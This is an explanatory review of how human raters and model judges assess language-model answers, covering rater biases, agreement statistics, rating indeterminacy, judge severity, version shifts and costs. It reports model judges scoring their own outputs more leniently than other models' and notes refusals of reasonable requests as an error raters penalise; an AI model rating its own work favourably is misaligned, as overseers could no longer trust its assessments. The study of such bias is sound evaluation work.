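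The lawyers chose the answer that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time, while their rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time. A choice took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes. But the answers meant to be better were also longer. The researchers regenerated some of the weaker answers to make them longer than the better ones, and estimated that about two-thirds of the choices' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers would have chosen the better answer only about 56% of the time, close to the figure for rubrics. Length may have contributed to the rubric result too, and a longer legal answer may be better if it covers more edge cases.

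Written comments can explain a rater's choice. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an Nvidia dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators justified each preference in 10 to 50 words. Raters can use comments to mention an attribute that no list contains, but a rater who trusts an answer because it sounds confident is unlikely to write that down.

A thumbs-up comes from someone with a real need, which is an advantage over hired raters, but it doesn't show whether the user liked the facts, the tone or being agreed with. Other user behavior, such as ending a conversation, is even harder to interpret, since the answer may have solved the problem or been hopeless.

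### When people are the authority

A person who asks a model to reword an awkward email is the best judge of whether the new version sounds like her. She is also the best judge of whether an explanation was clear to her or a joke made her laugh. In each case, her reaction is part of what makes the answer good.

A patient who asks about a painkiller can tell whether the answer was clear and addressed his worry, but he can't tell from reading it whether the dosage is correct. A pharmacist may know, and the patient could find out from the leaflet in the box. How well a person judges attributes like correctness depends on what they know and how much time they spend checking.

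The question "Was this useful to me?" falls between these cases. The user knows what she wanted, but she may learn only later whether the advice worked. Hired raters start out knowing less than she does, because they have to imagine what she needed.

### How a confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what a single quality score captures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, written by four language models or taken from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error:

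- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- exceeding a chatbot's scope, such as offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the request
- self-contradiction

Different crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score, using a form of regression that drops weak predictors. Six of the ten types had an effect. Refusal lowered scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistency with the request lowered them much less. The other four were rare, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much people mind them.

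The crowdworkers also had trouble judging errors separately, although their instructions told them to. As a check, the researchers showed them some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, which doesn't make their statements false, but the crowdworkers marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression affects the scores for particular attributes.

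In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of 1,500 answers with hidden instructions to the models. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. A third was to use short, simple words, and a fourth was to use complex, technical language. Because the instructions could change the real number of errors, the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

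| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most errors in every style except the cautious one, and they missed more when the tone was confident. They found factual errors least often in the assertive answers and most often in the cautious ones, but the researchers found them about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, so an evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have picked the wrong style. Complexity had little effect on the crowdworkers' judgments of factuality.

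The researchers knew their own hypothesis, so they were not neutral judges, and they checked only about 60 answers in each style. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These problems make the exact error rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Limited effort probably explains part of the gap. Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven types of error in two answers. In the first experiment they agreed fairly well about factual errors, with a chance-corrected score of 0.64, but raters will also agree when they all overlook the same mistakes.

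The more recent *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) supports the general finding. Its evaluators were more satisfied with answers that had more depth and more references, even when the quality was questionable. This preference resembles the weight PRISM participants gave to length. The evaluators also merged the criteria on their forms into a few overall impressions.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) qualifies the finding. The study added a marker, such as an appeal to authority or popular opinion, to each answer and left the body unchanged. People's ratings of factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality moved by less than 0.30 points. People seem able to ignore such a marker when the rest of the answer stays the same. A confident tone throughout an answer is harder to discount, because the rater never sees the same claims in a neutral tone.

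The way evaluators ask for an overall score can also affect what it measures. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, some crowdworkers checked answers for a list of errors before giving an overall score. Their scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. Seeing the list may have reminded them to care about errors. But the same person marked the errors and gave the overall score, so a general dislike of an answer could also have affected both.

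### How much people agree on each attribute

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports annotator agreement for five attributes in another dataset from Nvidia. About 1,000 annotators in the United States followed written guidelines and rated answers on five-point scales, with at least three people rating each answer. The table gives weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

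| Attribute | First round | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The improvements included clearer guidance on difficult cases, such as whether an answer must be coherent with earlier turns of the conversation. But the researchers also removed annotators who often disagreed with others and, for each answer, kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Both steps raise kappa even if nobody's judgment improves, so the table can't show how much the clearer guidance helped. The kappa of 0.89 for overall preference in *HelpSteer3-Preference* has the same problem.

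People may be able to recognise coherence even though annotators' agreement on it was low. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, so the scores varied little and small disagreements lowered measured agreement a lot. High agreement on correctness also needs careful interpretation, because correctness scores correlated at 0.94 with helpfulness scores. This could mean that users mostly want correct answers, or that annotators formed one impression and recorded it under both attributes.

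The way an evaluator phrases an attribute can matter as much as the attribute itself. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), six people rated each of 200 simulated user requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement on how the requests ranked was 0.80 for brevity but only 0.43 for informality. Yet in *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, people agreed less about conciseness than about rule-like attributes such as the correct use of honorifics. One likely reason is that people can easily tell which of two texts is shorter but disagree about how short a spoken answer should be.

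### Experts and crowdworkers

Crowdworkers often agree poorly with one another. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well 900 answers supported the user's control over their own decisions. Krippendorff's alpha between one crowdworker and the average of the others was typically only 0.32. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that crowdworkers varied in how well they marked errors, even after passing a qualification test.

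In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) show which attributes need training. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, using its default style or playing a friend or a therapist. They measured whether replies soothed the poster, reframed the situation, or endorsed the poster's interpretation of it, for example by agreeing that a friend had acted out of malice.

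Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public then assessed a sample of the replies. The last column below shows how often the majority of lay raters noticed a behaviour that both trained raters had marked as present.

| Behaviour | Agreement between trained raters | Reliability of a single lay rater | Share noticed by lay majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
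| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

Lay raters missed 12 of 30 clear instances of endorsement. In the main experiment, the friend role endorsed the writer's view more often than the therapist role and reframed it less. But lay raters found the two roles almost equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a 0-to-4 scale. A developer who looked only at helpfulness would not learn that the friend role was more likely to reinforce a user's grievance.

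With only 30 instances, the true share that lay raters notice could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, so training doesn't make it easy to judge. Endorsement can be appropriate when someone really has been treated badly, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether it harmed anyone.

Averaging lay ratings can't correct a mistake that most lay raters share. Experts also share tendencies, as the effect of length on the lawyers suggests. The lawyers agreed with the majority of their colleagues only 66.2% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the answers.

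### Is disagreement noise or information?

An evaluator can treat disagreement among raters as noise. This assumes that each answer has a correct score, that careless or confused raters miss it in different directions, and that averaging their scores brings the result closer to it. Wang and colleagues mostly did this in *HelpSteer2*. They discarded about half of all annotations, including every answer on which raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. They acknowledge that some of those differences may have come from personal preference.

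Other researchers argue that disagreement between annotators is informative. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) traces this argument to Aroyo and Welty (2015), who held that disagreement can reveal ambiguous items, and to Davani and colleagues (2022), who showed that majority votes can erase real differences between annotators. If seven people find a joke harmless and three members of the group it mocks find it degrading, the majority label "harmless" hides the three judgments an evaluator most needs to see.

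Disagreement among annotators comes partly from the texts and partly from the annotators' own inconsistency. In one test in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers disagreed more about the ten texts on which language models had agreed least than about the ten on which the models had agreed most. They also disagreed more about texts that had divided other human annotators. Random carelessness would not concentrate on the same texts. However, in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who were given the same five questions again, knowingly or not, gave the same score only 82% of the time on average.

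Repeated ratings help to distinguish noise from real disagreement. If a rater changes her score when she sees the same answer again, at least some of her disagreement with others is noise, which averaging will reduce. If two raters each stick to different scores, they either read the item differently or value different things. More context or a clearer definition may resolve a difference in reading, but a difference in values will remain, and the evaluator should then report each group's scores separately.

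### Items with more than one defensible rating

A single rater may also consider two ratings reasonable for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or the definition is vague. "You people never learn" might be toxic if said to an ethnic group and harmless if said to the speaker's football team.

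Most rating tasks force the rater to pick one label, which hides whether they would also have accepted another. Suppose 100 people rate a comment, and 50 choose "toxic" and 50 "not toxic". Half may be certain that it is toxic and half certain that it isn't, or all 100 may consider both labels reasonable and pick one at random. Only 50 people would accept the label "toxic" in the first case, but all 100 would in the second. A moderator who removes any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic should therefore keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second.

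Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit. They propose asking each rater for a *response set* instead, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable.

The difference matters when an evaluator uses human ratings to choose a model judge. A person and a model may both accept either label for a comment, but when each has to choose one, the person picks "not toxic" and the model picks "toxic". A comparison of forced choices counts this as a disagreement, even though both would accept either label.

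In one toxicity test, Guerdan and colleagues ranked eight models by how well they matched human ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Under response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. It reports that the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets.

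The researchers had no response sets from people, so these figures depend on an assumption about how many raters would have accepted more than one label. They simulated that share, starting from people's forced choices. When it was small, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets, but the gap widened once it reached about 20% to 30%. An experiment that asked people for both kinds of rating would show how often the share is that high.

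The easiest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. An evaluator who already has a large set of forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small part of it, then use them to correct the rest. In the simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. However, response sets may take raters more effort, and whoever uses the scores still has to decide what to do with ambiguous items, such as whether a comment that might be toxic should stay up.

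### Output that raters cannot check

Careful questions don't help if the rater lacks the knowledge or time to answer them. Chi and colleagues explicitly asked lay raters to look for endorsement, but the raters still missed 40% of the clear instances. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

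One response is to leave out what raters can't judge. *HelpSteer2* excluded prompts that contained code because its annotators lacked programming expertise. This protects the quality of the ratings but leaves the dataset with little evidence about a common use of language models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Nvidia instead recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code, and encouraged them to search the internet. Specialists are expensive, though. Yang and colleagues value the 242 hours their lawyers spent on 30 tasks at about $48,500.

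Experts can save time by writing a rubric once for others to apply. A nurse might not know the right dose for a child with kidney disease, but she can check whether an answer gives the dose that a specialist has written down. The expert has to anticipate what will distinguish good answers from bad ones, which is difficult. In *JudgmentBench*, about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria ended in ties between answers of different quality.

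Researchers have also proposed using models to help people check long or difficult output. A model can split a report into short claims and find a source for each, or write a critique that points to a suspicious step. Two models can argue for opposing answers while a person judges the debate. Each method gives the rater a smaller question than whether the whole report is correct.

The help may be as persuasive as the original error. Si and colleagues (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that people rely too much on a model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong. An evaluator can test an aid by planting known errors in some answers and comparing how many of them raters find with and without it. The test should also include correct answers with mistaken critiques, since an aid that makes raters reject good work could otherwise look like a success.

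## What can models measure when they act as assessors?

A model can score an answer as well as help a person check it. Models are fast and cheap, and they tend to give the same answer a similar score each time. But they can be consistently wrong, and how often they are wrong depends heavily on the attribute and on what the evaluator gives them to compare the answer with.

### Kinds of model-based assessor

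| Assessor | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Learned metric, such as BLEURT or COMET | An output and usually a reference text | One number |
| Reward model | A prompt and an answer | One number, which predicts how much people would like the answer |
| Model judge | Written instructions and one or more answers, sometimes with a reference | A score, a choice or a ranking, often with an explanation |
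| Decision model | An answer and a list of criteria | A probability for each permitted verdict, with no explanation |

Researchers train learned metrics and reward models on human judgments, so the training data determine which attribute these tools measure. Measuring a different attribute requires new data, whereas an evaluator using a model judge only has to rewrite the instructions, which explains much of the judge's appeal. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that model judges can score answers singly, in pairs or in longer lists, and that developers also use them to label data and provide rewards during training.

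Decision models are newer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Both work like classifiers. They read an answer with its whole rubric and return a probability for each possible verdict on each criterion.

### From prompt to score

Han and colleagues compared judges that all followed the same procedure, which measures how well an answer matches a reference. Suppose the question is when and where a treaty was signed. If the reference is "in Rome in 1957" and the answer is only "in 1957", the answer matches the date but omits the place.

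1. The evaluator sends the judge two prompts. Both contain the question, the answer and the reference, but in different orders, so that a preference for whichever text comes first tends to cancel out.
2. For each prompt, the judge returns 0 (no match), 2 (partial match) or 4 (exact match). Here it might return 2 for one prompt and 4 for the other.
3. The evaluator divides each rating by 4, which gives 0.5 and 1.
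4. She averages the two, for a final score of 0.75.

Three trained experts and 54 models scored the same 1,994 answers. The average kappa between two experts was 0.80, and half of the models agreed with the experts about that well or slightly better. Newer models were not always better judges. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, reached a kappa of 0.81, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.77.

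The reference makes the task much easier, because the judge can compare two short texts without knowing anything about the treaty. The result is good evidence that models can measure correctness when someone has already written down the correct answer, but little evidence of how well they would do without one.

### One attribute at a time or the whole rubric

An evaluator measuring several attributes can ask about all of them in one prompt or send a separate prompt for each. Separate prompts cost more, but not in proportion to the number of attributes. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, they cost about 1.8 times as much as a single prompt for two of the three judges and 1.2 times as much for the third. The judges did about equally well against the decision models with either method.

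The main argument for separate prompts is that they reduce the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which marks five competencies separately. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left among a judge's five marks after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and the judge's severity. When six of the cheaper judges marked each competency in a separate prompt, halo fell for five of them, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

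Human raters may show just as much halo. Sunkavalli had registered a comparison in advance, and in that comparison the judges looked worse, with an average halo of 0.26 against 0.15 for trained people. But the judges had marked Portuguese essays and the people had marked English ones, on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges mark the English essays too, on the same criteria as the people, and the result reversed:

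| Essay set | Median judge | Human rater 1 | Human rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question open, which seems right because the second comparison was made after the first result was known, and the measure is unstable. The same people's halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only human raters. The data do, however, rule out a confident claim that models are worse than people in this respect.

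Separate scores are of little use when halo is severe. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined how well judges' scores on the stated criteria explain their overall verdicts on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark on which a judge compares models' answers to difficult requests. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criteria left more than 90% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. The paper also reports correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. A reader of such scores would learn almost nothing new from a second criterion, and little about why one answer won.

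Separate prompts also have a small drawback. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges favoured their own output slightly more when they saw one criterion at a time. But separate prompts roughly halved the halo in Sunkavalli's test, so they are still the better default if the evaluator wants to know how the attributes differ. If she only needs a total, the cheaper single prompt may be enough.

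### How often researchers check their judges

Model judges have spread quickly in research. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 papers about generating open-ended text. Of these, fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a model judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025.

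Papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation, after adjusting for year, task and conference, so judges have not simply replaced people. But researchers often don't compare the two. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 433 also had human ratings, and only 254 of these reported how well the two matched. Most of the other 179 had measured at least one attribute both ways, so researchers could have made the comparison with data they already had. In 2025, 16% of all the papers, or about a third of those with a judge, reported this comparison.

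Where researchers did check, how well judges agreed with people depended on the attribute. Yang and colleagues collected correlations between the two from 70 papers, and the median was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Judges also matched people poorly on how useful a text was for its task.

Correlations for fluency can be low even when model judges recognise fluent text, because current models rarely write ungrammatical sentences and most outputs deserve similar scores. People also disagree about attributes like fluency. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators scored 5,364 answers on six attributes. Model judges matched the annotators best on the attributes where the annotators agreed most with one another, such as completeness and helpfulness.

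Sometimes the model judge and the human raters have answered different questions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges against the fluency ratings in SummEval, a set of human-rated news summaries. The original raters had judged whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One paper gave its judge that definition, another used a new one that included word choice, and the third gave none. The original raters had also compared five summaries side by side on a five-point scale, while the judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales up to 3, 5, 10 or 100.

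Papers are often just as vague about automatic metrics. Yang and colleagues had two annotators examine 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers. Only 21% to 36% of the mentions included the attribute the metric was supposed to measure. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49), but even by the higher figure, most mentions omitted the attribute.

A reported check can also look better than it is. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) object that researchers usually validate judges by raw agreement alone. Across the 21 judges they tested, kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement, so a judge with 80% agreement could have a kappa of only about 0.4. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers about evaluating AI agents and found no chance-corrected statistic in 26 of them. Caban picked the papers by hand to cover known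 problems, so the share across the field may be lower.

### Why judges agree on attributes but not on winners

Two judges can choose different winners because they see different qualities in the answers or because they care about different qualities. To separate these explanations, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. The judges chose an overall winner and, in separate prompts, decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or specificity.

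Pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 19 judges compared two answers about working out at home. Eight preferred one and eleven preferred the other, but all 19 rated the same answer more specific, and all 18 with a stable judgment rated the other more insightful. The judges differed mainly in how much weight they gave each attribute. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness overall.

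An evaluator should therefore be wary of asking a judge which answer is "better", because each judge applies its own priorities. If she asks about individual attributes instead, she can choose their weights herself or fit them to human choices.

The 85.9% is an optimistic figure, though. Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if both judges gave the same verdict when the answers swapped places, which removes many of the hard cases, and they left out two judges with a severe preference for one position. The average also hides some important exceptions:

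| Attribute | Agreement between judges that chose different winners |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% |

Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so agreement on factual accuracy was weak, even though judges who know the answer should agree. Agreement on hallucination rate was much higher, which is odd because the two attributes overlap. Perhaps judges look for visible signs of invention when they rate hallucination and rely on their own knowledge when they rate accuracy, but the study did not test this.

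Yang and colleagues compared judges with people and found that judges did best on overall quality. Cao and colleagues mostly compared judges with one another. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, because judges that agree about which text is more coherent may still all disagree with human readers.

### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Model judges are fairly consistent, though less so than one might expect of a program. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a judge changes its verdict when it is given the same question again. At a temperature of 1.0, a common setting for how much randomness a model uses, verdicts flipped 13.6% of the time on average. On 28% of the questions they flipped much more often, and an evaluator would need at least 15 repetitions for a dependable majority. In a comparison with matched designs, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026)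 found judges more consistent with themselves than human experts were, and far more consistent than crowdworkers.

Noise can be larger than the differences that researchers report. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates that two systems' scores on a scale from 0 to 5 must differ by 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark, to be distinguishable from noise. The median improvement in published papers was 0.28 points.

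More repetitions reduce noise but can't correct a shared or systematic error. A judge that always prefers the first answer it reads is perfectly consistent, but its verdicts carry no information about the answers. Norman and colleagues found judges that repeated their verdicts reliably and also had a severe bias towards one position.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in legal reasoning. GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court's method has four steps, one of which is to ask whether the state's interference was lawful. Three senior law students and three strong models acting as judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had carried out each step, compared with the Court's judgment.

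| Comparison of comprehensiveness ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the three judges (alpha) | 0.41 |
| Agreement among the three students (alpha) | 0.09 |
| Correlation of each judge with the students' average | 0.16 to 0.33 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. Calling them reliable is generous, because an alpha of 0.41 is well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. Raina and colleagues may be right that the judges are not a valid substitute, but the students' ratings are too noisy to establish it. Most of the ratings were 4 or 5, and the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so there was little variation for any two raters to agree about.

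If one student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of about 0.23. The attenuation formula then limits even a flawless judge's expected correlation with that average to √0.23, or 0.48. The best judge's correlation of 0.33 looks less poor against that limit. The students and the judges also ranked the three prompts that the researchers had given GPT-5.4 in the same order. So the judges' average scores could identify the best prompt, but their scores for single answers remain in doubt.

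Reliability statistics cannot settle such doubts. With the judge that marked short science answers, Zhu also tested an index that educational researchers use for pass-or-fail exams. The judge made the correct pass-or-fail decision 90% to 96% of the time, but its score on the index, which a reader could easily mistake for that percentage, was only 0.52 to 0.74, depending on the pass mark. The correct marks themselves scored only 0.54 to 0.68, because the index depends on how far the answers lie from the pass mark.

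A good judge can thus have a low reliability figure, and a biased one can have a high figure. An evaluator needs some answers with known correct scores to measure how often a judge is right, and she has to vary the wording of the prompt to see whether it affects the verdicts.

### Severity and changes of version

In the essay study, the 12 judges differed greatly in severity, an error that correlation does not measure. All of them correlated about equally well with the human marks, at 0.47 to 0.56. But on ENEM's scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B marked essays 30 points higher than people did on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points lower.

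The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so the judges may be less harsh than they appear. But the 219-point spread between the judges doesn't depend on those marks. Trained people vary much less. On the English essays, the average marks of two human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

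Such differences matter most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, the judge Nova Lite would have failed 56% of all the essays even though their human marks were high enough to pass.

The design of the prompt also affects severity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models as judges of whether answers to 600 questions were correct. Accuracy seldom changed with the design, but a more detailed prompt lowered a measure of leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Two judges can therefore make the same number of mistakes, one by accepting wrong answers and the other by rejecting right ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff still consider judges "broadly trustworthy in aggregate", which fits the accuracy results but would not reassure someone whose judge misses most of the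 errors she wants to catch.

A new version of a judge can shift the scores even when the prompt stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of judge | Change in the average mark (0–1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

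If a school switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms, its students' marks would fall sharply even if their writing had not changed. The school might not be able to keep using the old version. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the study's account halfway through, before the model had marked any English essays.

Evaluators can detect most of these changes by giving both versions the same essays. With twenty essays, they would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but they would need about 100 to detect the 19-point shift. Marking each essay several times does not help. Most judges were already consistent after one marking, and on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human marks than two trained people were from each other.

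### Do judges favour their own output?

A model that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or its answers may really be better. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

judge's score = a × human score + b (only if the judge wrote the answer)

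The number *b* is the self-preference. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.25, and people score two answers at 0.5, the judge will score another model's answer at 0.40 and its own at 0.65. Among nine judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

Those models are now old, and human ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. Pombal and colleagues tested newer judges on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated a ratio:

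self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing its own answers / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' answers

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failed outputs and 10% of other models' has a ratio of 1.5, while a judge that is equally lenient towards all models, including itself, has a ratio of 1.

On the code tests, most of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 overstates the problem, because GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time and the ratio compares only its rare mistakes. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were further above 1 than chance could explain. The bias therefore persists under an objective criterion, but it can affect fewer of a capable judge's verdicts.

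Subjective criteria leave more room for self-preference. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, self-preference moved some models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five judges did. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. However, several judges, including both Llama models, judged their own outputs more harshly than those of other models. The verdicts treated as correct were only the panel's majority vote, and the panel included models from most of the same families.

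Asking a judge to choose between two answers made the bias much worse than asking it to check criteria or give a score. This may be because a judge can more easily recognise its own answer when it appears next to a rival's. An evaluator who has to compare a model with its competitors should use a judge from an unrelated family and avoid asking any judge to choose between its own answer and another.

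### What judges cost, and where they share errors

The case for model judges is partly economic. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, five assessors gave verdicts on 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion, from benchmarks that people had already scored:

| Assessor | Approximate cost of all verdicts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | 14 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
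| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20 | 16 minutes |
| Jev | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| The Decider | $0.06 | 2 to 3 minutes |

By comparison, the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* spent time worth about $48,500 on 30 tasks. Their work was harder, but the difference in cost is so large that an evaluator who could pay people to score only a sample of outputs can afford to have a model score all of them.

The cheapest assessors were often as accurate as the others. The decision models, Jev and the Decider, were each compared with three judges on nine sets of answers. Jev was significantly less accurate than the judge in four of its 27 comparisons, and the Decider in five.

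These assessors also did fairly well compared with human raters. On six sets with several human raters and graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch measured how well each person matched the average of the other raters. Jev and the three judges matched the human labels better than individual raters matched that average on four of the six sets. The comparison slightly favours the models because their target averages one more rating and so contains less noise.

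On some sets, though, the judges' scores carried little information about the answers. On a set drawn from HelpSteer2, giving every answer the same rating on a given attribute would have matched the human label 60% of the time. The three judges matched it 39% to 55% of the time.

The judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets with graded scales. When Jev was confident and wrong on those sets, the judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

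Some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the labels, because people were divided on most of Jev's confident mistakes. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the rubrics left out. In either case, agreement among several models on a score is less reason for confidence than it would be if the models erred independently.

### Which attributes suit a model judge

Judges do best when they can compare the answer with something they have been given. The clearest case is checking correctness against a reference. Another is checking an answer against a list of specific points, and Zhu's judge decided correctly on about 95% of these. Its mistakes were also easy to locate, since five of the 130 lines in the checklists accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. An evaluator can rewrite those five lines, but she has little to act on if she only learns that a judge's "quality" score is unreliable.

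If a program can check an attribute, it is better to use the program than a model. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, the best judge of simple instructions was right 91% of the time on rules that code can check perfectly. On code tests, accuracy ranged from 46% for the smallest model to 97% for GPT-5, so the choice of judge matters most when the criterion takes skill to apply.

Comparisons on a describable quality, such as which answer is more specific, are also promising because different model judges mostly agree on them. There is less evidence that people would agree with the judges. Cao and colleagues asked seven people about only 23 pairs. These people agreed with one another on attributes 92% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure whether they agreed with the judges.

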